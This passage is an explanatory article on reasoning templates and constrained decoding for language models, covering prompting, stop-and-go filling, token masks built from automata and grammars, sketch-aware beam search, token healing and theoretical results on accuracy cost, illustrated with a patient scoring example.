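# Template-constrained decoding: controlling how language models reason, and the cost in accuracy

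## Reasoning templates and free chain-of-thought

A reasoning template is a fixed text with gaps, or placeholders, that a large language model fills in a set order. The fixed text names the reasoning steps, and the model writes the content of one step in each gap. The template's designer chooses the steps and their order. In free chain-of-thought, the usual alternative, the model also works step by step towards an answer but determines the form and order of the steps itself. Templates make it easier for developers to check a model's work or pass it to other software, but researchers disagree about whether they also lead to more wrong answers.

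### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens: short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary, often whole words, often pieces of words such as "da". It starts from a prompt, which is the text that a user or developer supplies: instructions, a question, perhaps some worked examples. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token (the likeliest, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities) and appends it to the text, and the model computes again from the longer text. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. If x is the prompt and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is

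p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Two features of this process matter for templates. The model can write a correction, but it cannot delete earlier text. Each token also depends on all the text before it, including any the model didn't write. If a program inserts a sentence partway through the output, the model continues from that sentence just as it would from one it had generated.

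Chain-of-thought prompting relies on the second feature. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with the intermediate steps written out between question and answer. Large models imitated the pattern and solved many more arithmetic problems. At the time, the gain appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts); smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains. Researchers soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce the same behaviour without any examples, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

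Two side experiments by Wei and colleagues, on the models LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, bear on templates. In one, the model wrote its chain of thought after the answer, and accuracy was about the same as with no chain of thought. A template that asks for the result before the steps may therefore produce a justification that does little to improve the answer. In the other, the model wrote only an equation before answering. That helped on problems of one or two steps but did little on GSM8K, a harder set of mathematical word problems. The form of the intermediate text can therefore matter as well as its presence, so a template that restricts the form could lower accuracy.

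### One patient, three rules

Suppose a hospital scores patients by giving one point for a temperature above 38 °C, one for a heart rate above 90 beats a minute, and one for more than 20 breaths a minute. A patient's note gives a temperature of 38.6 °C, a heart rate of 84 and a breathing rate of 24, so the correct score is 2.

This example is a simpler version of a case that Leng, Cohen and colleagues adapted from MedCalc-Bench, a public test of medical calculation from patient notes, in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025). The test covers 55 calculators, according to the medical benchmark suite *Medmarks* (2026). Some apply a formula, and others, like the three rules above, count the criteria that a patient meets. The model must read the values out of the note and then apply the rules to them, and *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with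 Physician Oversight* (2025) points out that errors can enter at either stage. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports that in the original MedCalc-Bench results, models often failed even when given the right calculator. However, later audits found many of the benchmark's reference answers faulty, so the exact failure rates are hard to trust.

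A model using free chain-of-thought might answer like this:

> The patient has a fever of 38.6 °C, which is above 38, so that is one point. Breathing is also fast, at 24 breaths a minute, which adds another. The score is 2.

The total is right, but the heart-rate rule is missing. The omission doesn't affect the total because a heart rate of 84 adds no points, but with a heart rate of 95 the score would have been wrong. Leng and colleagues print a similar flawed example, in which the model uses the wrong measurement for the first rule, skips the second, never checks the units for the third, and still reaches the correct answer. They add that rewarding only correct final answers in training would reinforce such a chain.

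A template for the same task could look like this, with the placeholders in brackets:

```
Rules found: [RULES]
Check of rule 1: [CHECK 1]
Check of rule 2: [CHECK 2]
Check of rule 3: [CHECK 3]
Total points: [TOTAL]
```

And filled in:

```
Rules found: temperature above 38; heart rate above 90; breaths above 20
Check of rule 1: 38.6 is above 38, yes
Check of rule 2: 84 is not above 90, no
Check of rule 3: 24 is above 20, yes
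Total points: 2
```

The heart-rate rule now has its own line before the total, but the model can still fill that line incorrectly. If it writes "84 is above 90, yes" and a total of 3, the result is a valid-but-wrong output, which satisfies every formal rule but has the wrong content.

*Prompt Sketching for Large Language Models* (Beurer-Kellner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines a template as fixed stretches of text alternating with variables that the model completes. By that definition, free chain-of-thought is also a template. It consists of the question, the words "Let's think step by step", and one variable at the end for both the reasoning and the answer. It differs from other reasoning templates mainly in how many variables the designer includes and how much fixed text goes between them.

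### Asking, inserting and masking

A developer can impose the five lines above with three different strengths of control.

The weakest method is to describe the structure in the prompt, or show examples of it, and let the model generate freely. This doesn't guarantee the structure, because an instruction only shifts the probabilities of the tokens. How well it works depends heavily on the model and the structure. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters to answer GSM8K problems in JSON, a notation of named fields that other software can read. The share of usable outputs ranged from 0.2% for Gemma2-9B to 98.6% for Qwen3.5-4B. They counted strictly, rejecting even a correct object inside a Markdown code fence, which probably explains some of the low figures.

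Larger models follow templates more reliably when simply prompted to. In *Watch Your Steps*, Cohen and Cohen (2024) used worked examples to get Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3 to write its reasoning as a series of named steps, and over 99% of the steps were well formed. In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used only the prompt to get eight recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to follow templates designed by chemists. On average, the answers passed at least 97% of the checks on template structure in every family of tasks, but the rate fell to 77% for the worst pairing of model and task group, which was in reaction prediction. For someone building on strong current models, prompting may well be enough most of the time, but it doesn't guarantee that the output will follow the template.

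The next stronger method is to insert the template text during generation. A program writes "Check of rule 1:" into the output, lets the model continue to the end of the line, stops it, writes "Check of rule 2:", and so on. This is called stop-and-go filling, and it is the simplest of several insertion procedures. It guarantees that all the fixed text, including the heart-rate line, appears word for word and in order. The program has to stop the model after each gap. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show a model that is meant to fill a list of four items one at a time but, when nothing stops it, writes many items in the first gap. Insertion doesn't control the content of each gap. A model could fill the heart-rate check with "see above", and the template would still be complete.

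Masking controls what the model can write in the template's gaps. At each step, a program works out which tokens would break a rule, sets their probability to zero, and scales up the rest so that they again sum to one. Suppose the rule allows only a whole number from 0 to 3, and after "Total points:" the model gives 0.60 to "2", 0.20 to "3" and the remaining 0.20 to forbidden tokens such as "two", "approximately" and "7". Masking raises "2" to 0.75 and "3" to 0.25. This method, called constrained decoding, guarantees that every token the model produces obeys the rule, provided that a program can check the rule token by token. A program can check that the total is a whole number from 0 to 3, but not that the model has read the patient's note correctly, so in this example the wrong total, 3, still has a probability of 0.25.

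A mask also doesn't ensure that the model finishes. When Nguyen and colleagues added masking to the JSON test above, the usable share rose to between 88.4% and 100%. The shortfall most likely comes from outputs that hit the length limit before the closing brace. Commercial services now offer masking too. OpenAI announced one in August 2024 in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, and reported that a new version of GPT-4o matched complex JSON layouts every time, against under 40% for an older GPT-4 model. That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of masking, since OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand such layouts.

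### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Asking, inserting and masking are ways of imposing a rule. Nguyen and colleagues divide constraints into three types by what the rule is about, rather than how it is imposed. They use these types in a theorem about when masking can and cannot lower accuracy.

A format constraint controls the layout of the output. In the patient example, it might require a JSON object with a field called "total", whatever that field contains. A validity constraint excludes answers that are impossible regardless of what the note says. Three rules worth one point each cannot add up to 7 or −1, so the total has to be a whole number from 0 to 3. A reasoning constraint controls the steps themselves, for instance by requiring one check for each rule, in the written order, before any total.

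A rule's notation can obscure whether it constrains format or reasoning, so it is safer to classify the rule by what it excludes. A JSON object with one free-text field for reasoning, followed by a field for the answer, is mostly a format constraint, although it does make the reasoning come first. If the object instead has a separate field for each of the three checks, it is a reasoning constraint.

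Published measurements of accuracy loss mostly concern output formats rather than reasoning constraints. The studies that Nguyen and colleagues review mostly compare reasoning inside a prescribed format, usually JSON, with reasoning in ordinary prose. Software needs such formats, and they are easy to test. In their own small trial of reasoning constraints, Nguyen and colleagues forced the model to open with "Let's think step by step". This mostly helped a little or made no difference, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on the competition problems of AIME 2026. An opening phrase constrains reasoning far less than a template that prescribes every step. For people who want to control how a model reasons, results on JSON are only indirect evidence of what happens when a designer dictates, for example, that the heart-rate check comes second.

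### Two claimed benefits and a possible cost

Advocates make two claims for templates, the first of which is predictability. In the practitioner's guide *Schema-Guided Reasoning on vLLM*, Dubrov (2025) describes systems that work in a demonstration but skip reasoning steps and give inconsistent responses in daily use. Dubrov proposes writing the steps into a schema and enforcing it by masking. Insertion makes output predictable almost by definition, in the sense that the designer knows beforehand which steps will appear and where the total will stand. Predictability can also mean that the same patient gets the same score on every run, or after a harmless rewording of the note, but no template guarantees this, so it has to be measured.

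The second claim is that templates make reasoning easier to audit. A free chain can take nearly any form, which Cohen and Cohen regard as a main obstacle to analysing such chains. Naming the steps makes simple checks possible. Leng and colleagues catch a skipped rule by comparing the number of rules the model listed with the number of rule checks it wrote, which a few lines of code can do. The software company dottxt makes a similar case to its customers in *Chain of thought*, which replaces free "thinking" text with short, fixed fields for evidence and decision that reviewers can scan quickly.

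There are two reasons for caution about this. First, a complete trace (the written record of steps before the answer) may be full of mistakes. One task in the study by Guo and colleagues asked whether two strings of chemical notation stand for the same molecule. The models averaged 86.9% correct answers, but all the checked steps agreed with the reference solution in only 29.9% of cases. This could count in the template's favour, since without named steps nobody would have seen the disagreement. The second problem is harder to deal with, because an audit examines what the model wrote, which may not be what produced the answer. Researchers call the match between the two faithfulness. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described the chain as a window on the model's behaviour, but conceded that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question. A template makes the chain more orderly,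 but it is not clear that it also shows more of how the model reached its answer.

These benefits have to be weighed against the accuracy cost, which is accuracy with free chain-of-thought minus accuracy under the template or format. If a model scores 80% of patients correctly in its own words and 76% with the template, the cost is 4 percentage points. A negative cost means that the template helped. The measured cost depends heavily on the baseline. A template will often look good compared with an answer given without reasoning, simply because it gives the model room for some steps. The measured cost also depends on the scoring rule. If an evaluation counts a correct total as wrong because the program could not find it in the text, part of the measured difference comes from the parser rather than the reasoning.

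## How a template is enforced during generation

The simplest way to fill the patient template is to send the model the text up to the first gap, store its output as the value of that gap, append the next line of the template and call the model again. This often fails because nothing makes the model stop at the end of a gap. After "Rules found:" it may list the three rules, start a new line, check them in its own way and write a score. The program then stores all of this as [RULES] and appends "Check of rule 1:" below the finished answer.

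A gap in the middle of a sentence has the same problem. In *Prompting Is Programming*, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022) asked GPT-2 to name an expert on the circumference of the Earth, then used the rest of the template to prompt for that expert's answer. Some completions fitted the gap, such as "a physicist". Another named a man and went on to describe his doctorate and university post, so the next piece of the template was attached to a rambling sentence.

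### Filling one gap at a time

Stop-and-go filling prevents this by giving each placeholder a stopping phrase, a string that ends the gap as soon as it appears (in the patient template, a line break):

```
text ← instructions and the patient's note
for each piece of the template, in order:
    if the piece is fixed text:
        append it to text
    if the piece is a placeholder:
        repeat
            append the model's next token to text
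        until the stopping phrase appears or the model signals the end
        save what the model wrote under the placeholder's name
```

Two well-known tools work like this. *Prompting Is Programming* introduced LMQL, a query language in which the developer writes the template as ordinary strings with gaps in square brackets and adds conditions such as `STOPS_AT(JOKE, "?")`. In Guidance, a library from Microsoft, a gap is a function call such as `gen(name="answer", stop="Q:")`. Both tools insert text that is already determined without having the model generate it. If a Guidance template offers a choice between "SEARCH" and "RESPOND", the model generates only the first token of the chosen word, and the program supplies the rest.

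Both also allow ordinary code between the pieces of the template. A program could count the entries in [RULES] and write one check line for each, so the same template would work for calculators with three rules or ten. This weakens the guarantee, because a rule the model leaves out of its list gets no check line. Code can also choose the next part of the template based on an earlier answer. In *Prompt Sketching*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tested this by having gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct call a calendar, email or weather tool, each with different fields. The template first made the model pick a tool and then inserted the fields for that tool. All 100 calls were valid, compared with 38 of 100 when the model was given only instructions and examples.

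A stopping phrase can end a reasoning step too early if it also appears within the step. In the patient example, a full stop would cut "38.6 is above 38" down to "38.". Something similar seems to have happened in a date puzzle in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' appendix. The gap for the conclusion ends at "10 days before Sept.", apparently because the abbreviation's full stop triggered the stopping phrase. The model then picked the wrong date, although we can't tell from one example whether the cut caused the error.

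Stop-and-go filling also requires a model that will continue from a half-written output each time the program calls it. According to its documentation, Guidance fully supports only models that run on the developer's own hardware, and supports only JSON generation for the hosted models of OpenAI and Azure.

### From a rule to a token mask

Stopping phrases control where a gap ends. To control what goes into it, the program needs a mask. Let y be all the text so far, including the prompt, and let m(t) be 1 if the rule allows token t next and 0 if it doesn't. The program then draws the next token from

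p′(t | y) = m(t) · p(t | y) / Z, where Z = Σₛ m(s) · p(s | y).

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. In the earlier example with the patient's total, Z was 0.80, so the probability of "2" rose from 0.60 to 0.75. If no allowed token remains, LMQL stops without a valid filling.

The harder part is computing m quickly for a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Programs do this by turning the rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads text one character at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose the rule for [TOTAL] is a space, one digit from 0 to 3, and a line break. A programmer would write this as the regular expression ` [0-3]\n`, a regular expression being a compact notation for a pattern of characters. The automaton has four states:

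```
A --space--> B --0, 1, 2 or 3--> C --line break--> D (finished)
```

Any other character leads to a dead state, from which no path reaches D. States with a path to D are live. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives the set of allowed tokens in state q as

V_valid(q) = { w ∈ V : δ*(q, w) ∈ Q_live },

where V is the vocabulary, Q_live is the set of live states, and δ*(q, w) is the state that the automaton reaches from q after reading every character of the token w. In state A, the token " 2" (with its leading space) leads to C, so the mask allows it. The token " 7" leads to a dead state. So does " 20", because C accepts only a line break, and so does "2", because the space is missing.

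A token can start or end anywhere in a pattern, so one list of allowed tokens isn't enough. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an index, computed before generation starts, that records which tokens are allowed from each state of the pattern's automaton. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) reaches the same goal more generally by building a second automaton that converts each token into its characters and combining it with the pattern's automaton. The combined automaton reads tokens directly and accepts every way of splitting the same text into tokens, such as "foo" or "f" followed by "oo".

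Masks of this kind can also enforce consistency within a line. The threshold for heart rate is 90, so a regular expression can allow only "is not above 90, no" after a whole number up to 90, and only "is above 90, yes" after a larger one. This rules out the false line "84 is above 90, yes", but the expression doesn't prevent the model from writing 95 where the patient's note gives 84. Koo and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a shorthand rule that accepts only text copied from a given source. The rule would exclude "95" if it doesn't appear in the note, but the model could still copy 24, the breathing rate, into the heart-rate line.

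General JSON allows brackets nested to any depth, which regular expressions cannot describe. Developers instead write a grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves, and the program turns it into an automaton with a stack. An opening brace adds an entry to the stack and a closing brace removes one, so "}" is allowed only where a matching "{" is still open. The allowed tokens depend on the contents of the stack as well as the state, and the stack can grow without limit, so the program can't list every case beforehand.

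In *LLGuidance*, Moskal, Nori and colleagues describe a fast way to compute the mask. They arrange the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same opening characters share a branch, and they abandon a branch at the first illegal character. In their example of twelve tokens and a rule that allows only digits, rejecting "a" removes five tokens at once ("a", "ab", "an", "and", "ant"). Rejecting "1e" removes three more, leaving "1", "10", "103" and "108". On a demanding collection of JSON layouts, LLGuidance needed about 50 microseconds per mask on average. The processor can do this while the graphics chip computes the next probabilities, so masking adds almost no delay. OpenAI had switched its structured output service to LLGuidance by May 2025.

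A rule can also include the template's fixed text, so that masking forces the model to generate that text and it doesn't have to be inserted. Koo and colleagues give a pattern that requires the heading "Summary:" followed by three to five bullet points of free text. Similarly, LLGuidance translates a JSON layout with the fields "street", "city" and "zip" into a grammar that requires those fields in that order. A developer who can get only JSON from a hosted service could therefore still dictate the order of the steps by defining five fields, from the rules to the total.

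### Treating the template as one sequence

In stop-and-go filling the model writes each gap without seeing the fixed text that comes later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a list of four fun things to bring on a trip, in which the second item must be "Frisbee":

```
- [ITEM]
- Frisbee
- [ITEM]
- [ITEM]
```

Stop-and-go filling followed the template but produced the list "Frisbee, Frisbee, Camera, Snacks". The model chose "Frisbee" for the first gap, and the program then inserted the same word on the second line. A search over the whole template avoided the repetition and produced "Camera, Frisbee, Snorkeling gear, Hammock". The search favours likely text, which may still break an instruction. In this case, the prompt asked for single-word items, but "Snorkeling gear" is two words.

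To make such a search possible, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat the filled template as a single text. They call a template a sketch and write it as

S = p₁ v₂ p₃ v₄ … p_k,

where each p is a fixed chunk and each v is a variable, their word for a placeholder. (A sketch may also end with a variable, as the patient template does.) Filling in the variables gives a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, … that divides into chunks c₁, …, c_k. If n_j is the position of the last token in chunk j, and n₀ = 0, the probability of the filled template is

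p(c₁, …, c_k) = ∏ⱼ ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), with j from 1 to k and i from n_{j−1} + 1 to n_j.

This is the ordinary probability of a text, with the tokens grouped by chunk. It includes the probabilities of the fixed chunks too. The program puts "- Frisbee" on the second line, but the model still assigns that line a probability, which depends on what the first gap contains.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "Frisbee" a probability of 0.30 as the first item and "Camera" 0.20. A second line that repeats the word might have a probability of 0.01 after "Frisbee" and 0.10 after "Camera". The probability of both lines together is then 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003 for "Frisbee" and 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020 for "Camera", so "Camera" gives the more likely text even though "Frisbee" was the more likely first item.

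Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, can't make use of this. When it chooses the first item, it compares 0.30 with 0.20 and takes "Frisbee". The probability of the next line becomes available only after that choice is final, and it never affects a decision because only one text is allowed there. Greedy decoding of a sketch is therefore the same as stop-and-go filling with greedy choices inside the gaps. It fills each gap with the most likely tokens given the text before it, inserts the next fixed chunk and moves on.

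In the patient template, looking ahead could help with the list of rules. If the model lists only two, the later line "Check of rule 3:" becomes improbable, so a search would tend to prefer a filling that lists three. But if a developer used the template on a calculator with only two rules, the search would tend to favour a text with an invented third.

### Two ways to search: VAR and BEAMVAR

Finding the most probable filling of a whole template would require comparing exponentially many texts. Beam search is a common compromise. It repeatedly extends the n best partial texts, called beams, and keeps the n best results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues adapt it to templates in two ways, both of which they call sketch-aware decoding.

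Both need a fair way to compare texts of different lengths, because every extra token lowers a text's total probability. In their experiments the score of a text with |y| tokens was

score(y) = (1 / |y|^0.7) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Without the first factor, the search would tend to favour the shortest fillings. An exponent of 1 would give the average log-probability per token.

VAR, short for variable-level beam search, compares complete fillings of a gap:

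```
VAR with beam width n
beams ← { prompt }
for each placeholder, in order:
    append any fixed text that comes before it to every beam
    candidates ← empty
    for each beam:
        sample n complete fillings of the placeholder
        add the n extended texts to candidates
    beams ← the n candidates with the best scores
return the beam with the best score
```

With n = 2, VAR might start the trip list with "Frisbee" and "Camera" and keep both. It then appends "- Frisbee" to each and samples two versions of the third line for each, which gives four candidates. Their scores now include the fixed second line, so VAR will probably discard the two candidates whose first two lines are both "Frisbee".

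VAR's lookahead is limited because it selects beams before it appends the next piece of fixed text. A filling that fits that text well benefits only if it survives the selection. This makes no difference at the first gap, where there are only n candidates and all of them survive. At later gaps, VAR may discard the filling that would have fitted best. VAR also samples its candidates, so if both samples for the first gap are "Frisbee", there is no better filling to select.

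BEAMVAR, or variable-grid beam search, compares texts after every token instead of after every gap. A plain beam search would have trouble here because fixed text is often improbable. A beam that has just taken in "Check of rule 1:" may score worse than one that is still adding words to [RULES], and the search would keep dropping the texts that move forward. BEAMVAR therefore puts the beams into separate pools according to the placeholder that each is filling, and compares scores only within a pool:

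```
BEAMVAR with beam width n
beams ← { prompt }
repeat, up to a maximum length:
    append fixed text to every beam that has reached it
    extend each beam by each of its n likeliest next tokens
    sort the extended texts into pools, one per placeholder being filled
    divide the n places among the pools
    in each pool, keep the best-scoring texts that fit its places
    set aside the texts that have completed the template
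return the completed text with the best score
```

The program divides n equally among the pools in use and gives any remainder to the pool that is furthest along. If n is 5 and beams are filling [RULES], [CHECK 1] and [CHECK 2], the pools get one, one and three places. Places that a pool can't use go to pools further along, which keeps the search moving through the template. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set n to 2 in their main experiments, so when beams are filling two gaps, each pool gets only one place and the search is very narrow.

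BEAMVAR needs about as much computation as ordinary beam search of the same width. VAR has to follow up to n² texts at a time, which is n times as many. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured the difference on ten algebra questions with Llama-2 Chat 13B, using a beam width of 2. They added up the length of the text at every call to the model:

| Procedure | Tokens processed | Relative to greedy decoding without a template |
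|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with template (stop-and-go) | 27,222 | 0.56 |
| Greedy, no template | 48,568 | 1.00 |
| BEAMVAR, with template | 70,258 | 1.45 |
| VAR, with template | 77,814 | 1.60 |
| Greedy, no template, two worked examples in the prompt | 85,241 | 1.76 |

Stop-and-go filling required the least computation because the model doesn't have to generate the fixed text. Looking ahead required 2.5 to 3 times as much. These ratios are only a rough guide to the actual computation, since inference software usually stores earlier results instead of recomputing them at every call.

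Looking ahead matters most when the fixed text contains information that an earlier gap needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tested this with 100 puzzles in which text-davinci-003 had to complete a three-by-three grid using each number from 1 to 9 once. Some of the given numbers came after the gaps. Stop-and-go filling solved 15 puzzles, VAR with n = 3 solved 62, and BEAMVAR with n = 5 solved 66. When the template was reordered to put all the given numbers before the gaps, greedy decoding solved 98. If a designer is free to change the order, doing so works better than a search and takes less computation. On ordinary reasoning benchmarks, the advantage of searching was smaller and less consistent.

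The two search procedures also need more access than many hosted models offer. OpenAI has since restricted the interface that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues used, so nobody can now repeat their sketch-aware runs on its models.

### Token boundaries

Inserting fixed text causes a less obvious problem, because a program inserts tokens, not characters. In *The Art of Prompt Design*, Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023) describe what happens when a prompt ends in the middle of what would normally be one token. They gave the small model StableLM 3B the beginning of a web link, ending in "http:". The model should have continued with two slashes but wrote a space first, which broke the link.

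The cause is in the training text, where nearly every link contained StableLM's single token for "://". A colon on its own was therefore evidence that slashes did not follow. When Lundberg and Ribeiro sampled five continuations, only one began as a proper link, but all five did after they removed the colon from the prompt. Such splits are common because about 70% of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in that vocabulary begin a longer token.

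A trailing space in a template can easily cause the problem. In many vocabularies, the usual token for a word includes the space before it. Guidance's *Token healing* shows this with GPT-2 and the sentence "This is a fine day." If the prompt ends with a space after "a", the model can't use the common token " fine" and has to use the much rarer "fine". The fixed text in the patient template should therefore end at "Total points:" so that the model generates the space, and any mask on the total has to allow that space.

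Ending at the colon can also cause problems, as the link example shows. Guidance addresses this with token healing, which removes the last token of the prompt before generation starts. It then masks out every candidate for the first new token that doesn't begin with the removed characters. In the link example, it removes ":" and allows every token that starts with a colon, including "://". The developer's text stays intact, while the model chooses how to divide it into tokens.

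Token healing repairs the join between fixed and generated text but leaves the rest of the fixed text unchanged. In *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) had Mistral 7B write one sentence about a person as JSON, with and without Guidance templates. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less probable under the model. It was 4.17 for freely generated output and between 24.50 and 26.75 with the templates, even though token healing was on. This was a single prompt, and improbable text isn't necessarily bad. But each token depends on the text before it, so unnatural fixed text could also affect the reasoning that follows.

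### Valid outputs that a mask excludes by accident

Masks can go wrong at token boundaries too. Grammars describe text in small units, such as a quotation mark, a colon or a number, and a token may cover several of them. Moskal and colleagues show a Llama vocabulary in which `":"` is one token. In JSON, it closes the name of a field, separates the name from the value, and opens the value. A simple mask that checks one unit at a time would reject this token even though the text is valid. The model then has to build the same text from smaller tokens or produce a layout with unusual tabs and spaces.

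Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a constrained decoding method minimally invasive if every valid output the model could generate for a given prompt without the constraint remains possible with it. A minimally invasive mask for the patient's total may exclude "two", because the rule requires a digit, but not " 2" merely because the space and the digit share a token. The definition protects only outputs that satisfy the rule. If the model would have left out the heart-rate check, minimal invasiveness does not guarantee the quality of the check that the template forces it to write.

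Their algorithm, DOMINO, achieves this for grammars. Before generation, it works out which sequence of units each token would run through from each position within a unit. During generation, a parser (a program that follows the grammar) rejects the sequences that are illegal at that point. A setting called k determines how many units ahead the parser looks. For example, after "(12" in a sum, k = 0 allows more digits, "+" and ")", but the token "+1" requires k to be at least 1. With no limit on k, the mask includes every valid token, which makes the method minimally invasive.

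To find out whether this matters for accuracy, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues gave Mistral 7B 400 mathematical word problems from GSM8K. In every run the prompt contained five worked examples and asked for reasoning and answer in the same JSON format:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 41.5% |
| Guidance, fixed template | 34.5% |
| llama.cpp, grammar | 37.5% |
| Guidance, flexible spacing | 40.3% |
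| DOMINO, k = 0 | 30.8% |
| DOMINO, k = 1 | 10.0% |
| DOMINO, no limit on k | 41.8% |

With 400 problems, differences of two or three percentage points could easily be chance, so flexible Guidance and unlimited DOMINO look about as accurate as no constraint. The seven-point drop with the fixed template and the larger drops with a short look-ahead are less likely to be chance. Oddly, k = 1 did much worse than k = 0, which suggests that allowing some of the longer tokens can be more disruptive than allowing none. Mistral 7B is an old and small model, and unusual spacing may affect stronger models less. But the model, the problems and the requested format were the same throughout, so the losses came from how the tools imposed the JSON, not from asking for JSON.

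## What theory predicts about accuracy

Two proofs about constrained decoding reach different conclusions because they cover different cases. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model restricted to a small set of outputs can solve fewer kinds of problem than an unrestricted one, when the restriction leaves no room to reason. Nguyen and colleagues proved that masking cannot lower the chance of the right answer when the masked and unmasked models have already written the same reasoning and only the answer remains. A reasoning template fits neither case neatly, because it leaves some room for reasoning but changes what the model writes there.

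### Room to reason

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, however hard the problem is. If a problem needs a longer chain of dependent steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write out intermediate results and run the layers again with that text as part of the input.

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits built from simple gates. A threshold gate, for example, outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a fixed depth (the length of the longest chain of gates) and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), circuits have become the standard comparison because a transformer's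 layers also work as a fixed number of parallel stages.

The proof by Banerjee and colleagues builds on an earlier result that a fixed-depth circuit can simulate one step of a transformer. Suppose the rule allows only a finite set of output strings, the longest of which has N tokens. If each step needs a circuit of depth C, then N stacked circuits have depth N × C. This depth stays constant as the input grows, so the masked model can solve only problems in TC⁰.

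Their example is deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. If the rule allows only "0" or "1", the model has a single step to find the answer. No fixed-depth threshold circuit can solve this problem in general unless TC⁰ equals NL, a class that contains it, and researchers widely believe the two differ.

Writing intermediate steps removes the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. They worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering an input of length n:

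| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best; no known reasoning problem benefits |
| About n | Any problem that a machine with a fixed set of states can solve |
| About n² | Also the route problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A required answer format is therefore harmless in principle if the rule leaves space for reasoning before the answer. Banerjee and colleagues show this by replacing the output grammar G with a grammar of the form "R, then G". R accepts any sequence of symbols from a finite set used to encode the steps of a computation. For every Turing machine, some transformer can then carry out the computation inside R and finish with an answer that satisfies G. In their practical method, the model reasons freely and the mask applies only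 between two markers. *SEVerA* (2026), a design for agents with verified outputs, uses the same argument. The model generates without a mask, and a program removes the reasoning before checking the result.

These proofs assume an idealised model that has a fixed number of layers, computes with a precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, and always makes the same choice for the same text. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. These results also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step, and Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that such modelling choices can change the results considerably.

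Banerjee and colleagues prove their negative result for finite sets of outputs and leave open whether it extends to infinite ones. Because the proof needs only a maximum length, it also covers a template with five gaps of at most 50 tokens each, and free chain-of-thought with a length limit, such as the 600 tokens that they allowed in their own mathematics experiments. The theorem therefore describes what happens when problems grow and the space for reasoning doesn't, not whether a particular template is worse than a particular free chain. A template with three check lines has this weakness, but one that adds a check line for every rule in the input does not.

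The theorem predicts no loss of accuracy for the patient score. Threshold circuits can compare numbers with thresholds and count how many criteria a patient meets, so in principle a model could do this part of the task in one step. If a trained model does better when it writes the checks out, the reason must be what it has learned, not the limits of its architecture.

### Why masking can't lower the chance of an allowed answer

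Nguyen and colleagues start from a model that has finished reasoning. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning trace, and Y\* = (s₁, …, s_T) the tokens of the right answer. Without a mask, the probability of this answer, p(Y\* | x, R), is the product of its token probabilities. A mask divides each of these factors by Zₜ, the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step. If the rule allows the right answer, none of the factors becomes zero, and the probability under the mask is

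p′(Y\* | x, R) = p(Y\* | x, R) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T).

Each Zₜ is a probability, so their product is at most 1, and dividing by that product can't lower the chance of the right answer. The chance rises if the mask removes any token to which the model gave positive probability along the way, and otherwise it stays the same.

The size of the gain depends on how much probability the rule excludes. In the patient example, the model gave "2" a probability of 0.60 and forbidden tokens a total of 0.20. Suppose "7" accounted for 0.05 of that total and words for the rest. A format constraint that accepts any number would leave Z at 0.85 and raise "2" to about 0.71. The validity constraint, which also excludes "7", raises it to 0.75. A model that already follows the format gains nothing from a format constraint but may still gain from a validity constraint.

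The derivation is about sampling, but the conclusion also holds for greedy decoding. If each token of the right answer is the most likely token at its step, it is still the most likely after a mask removes some of the others.

The theorem has two conditions that can fail in practice. One is that the mask must allow the answer in the tokens the model would use. The short look-ahead masks that lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K so much broke this condition.

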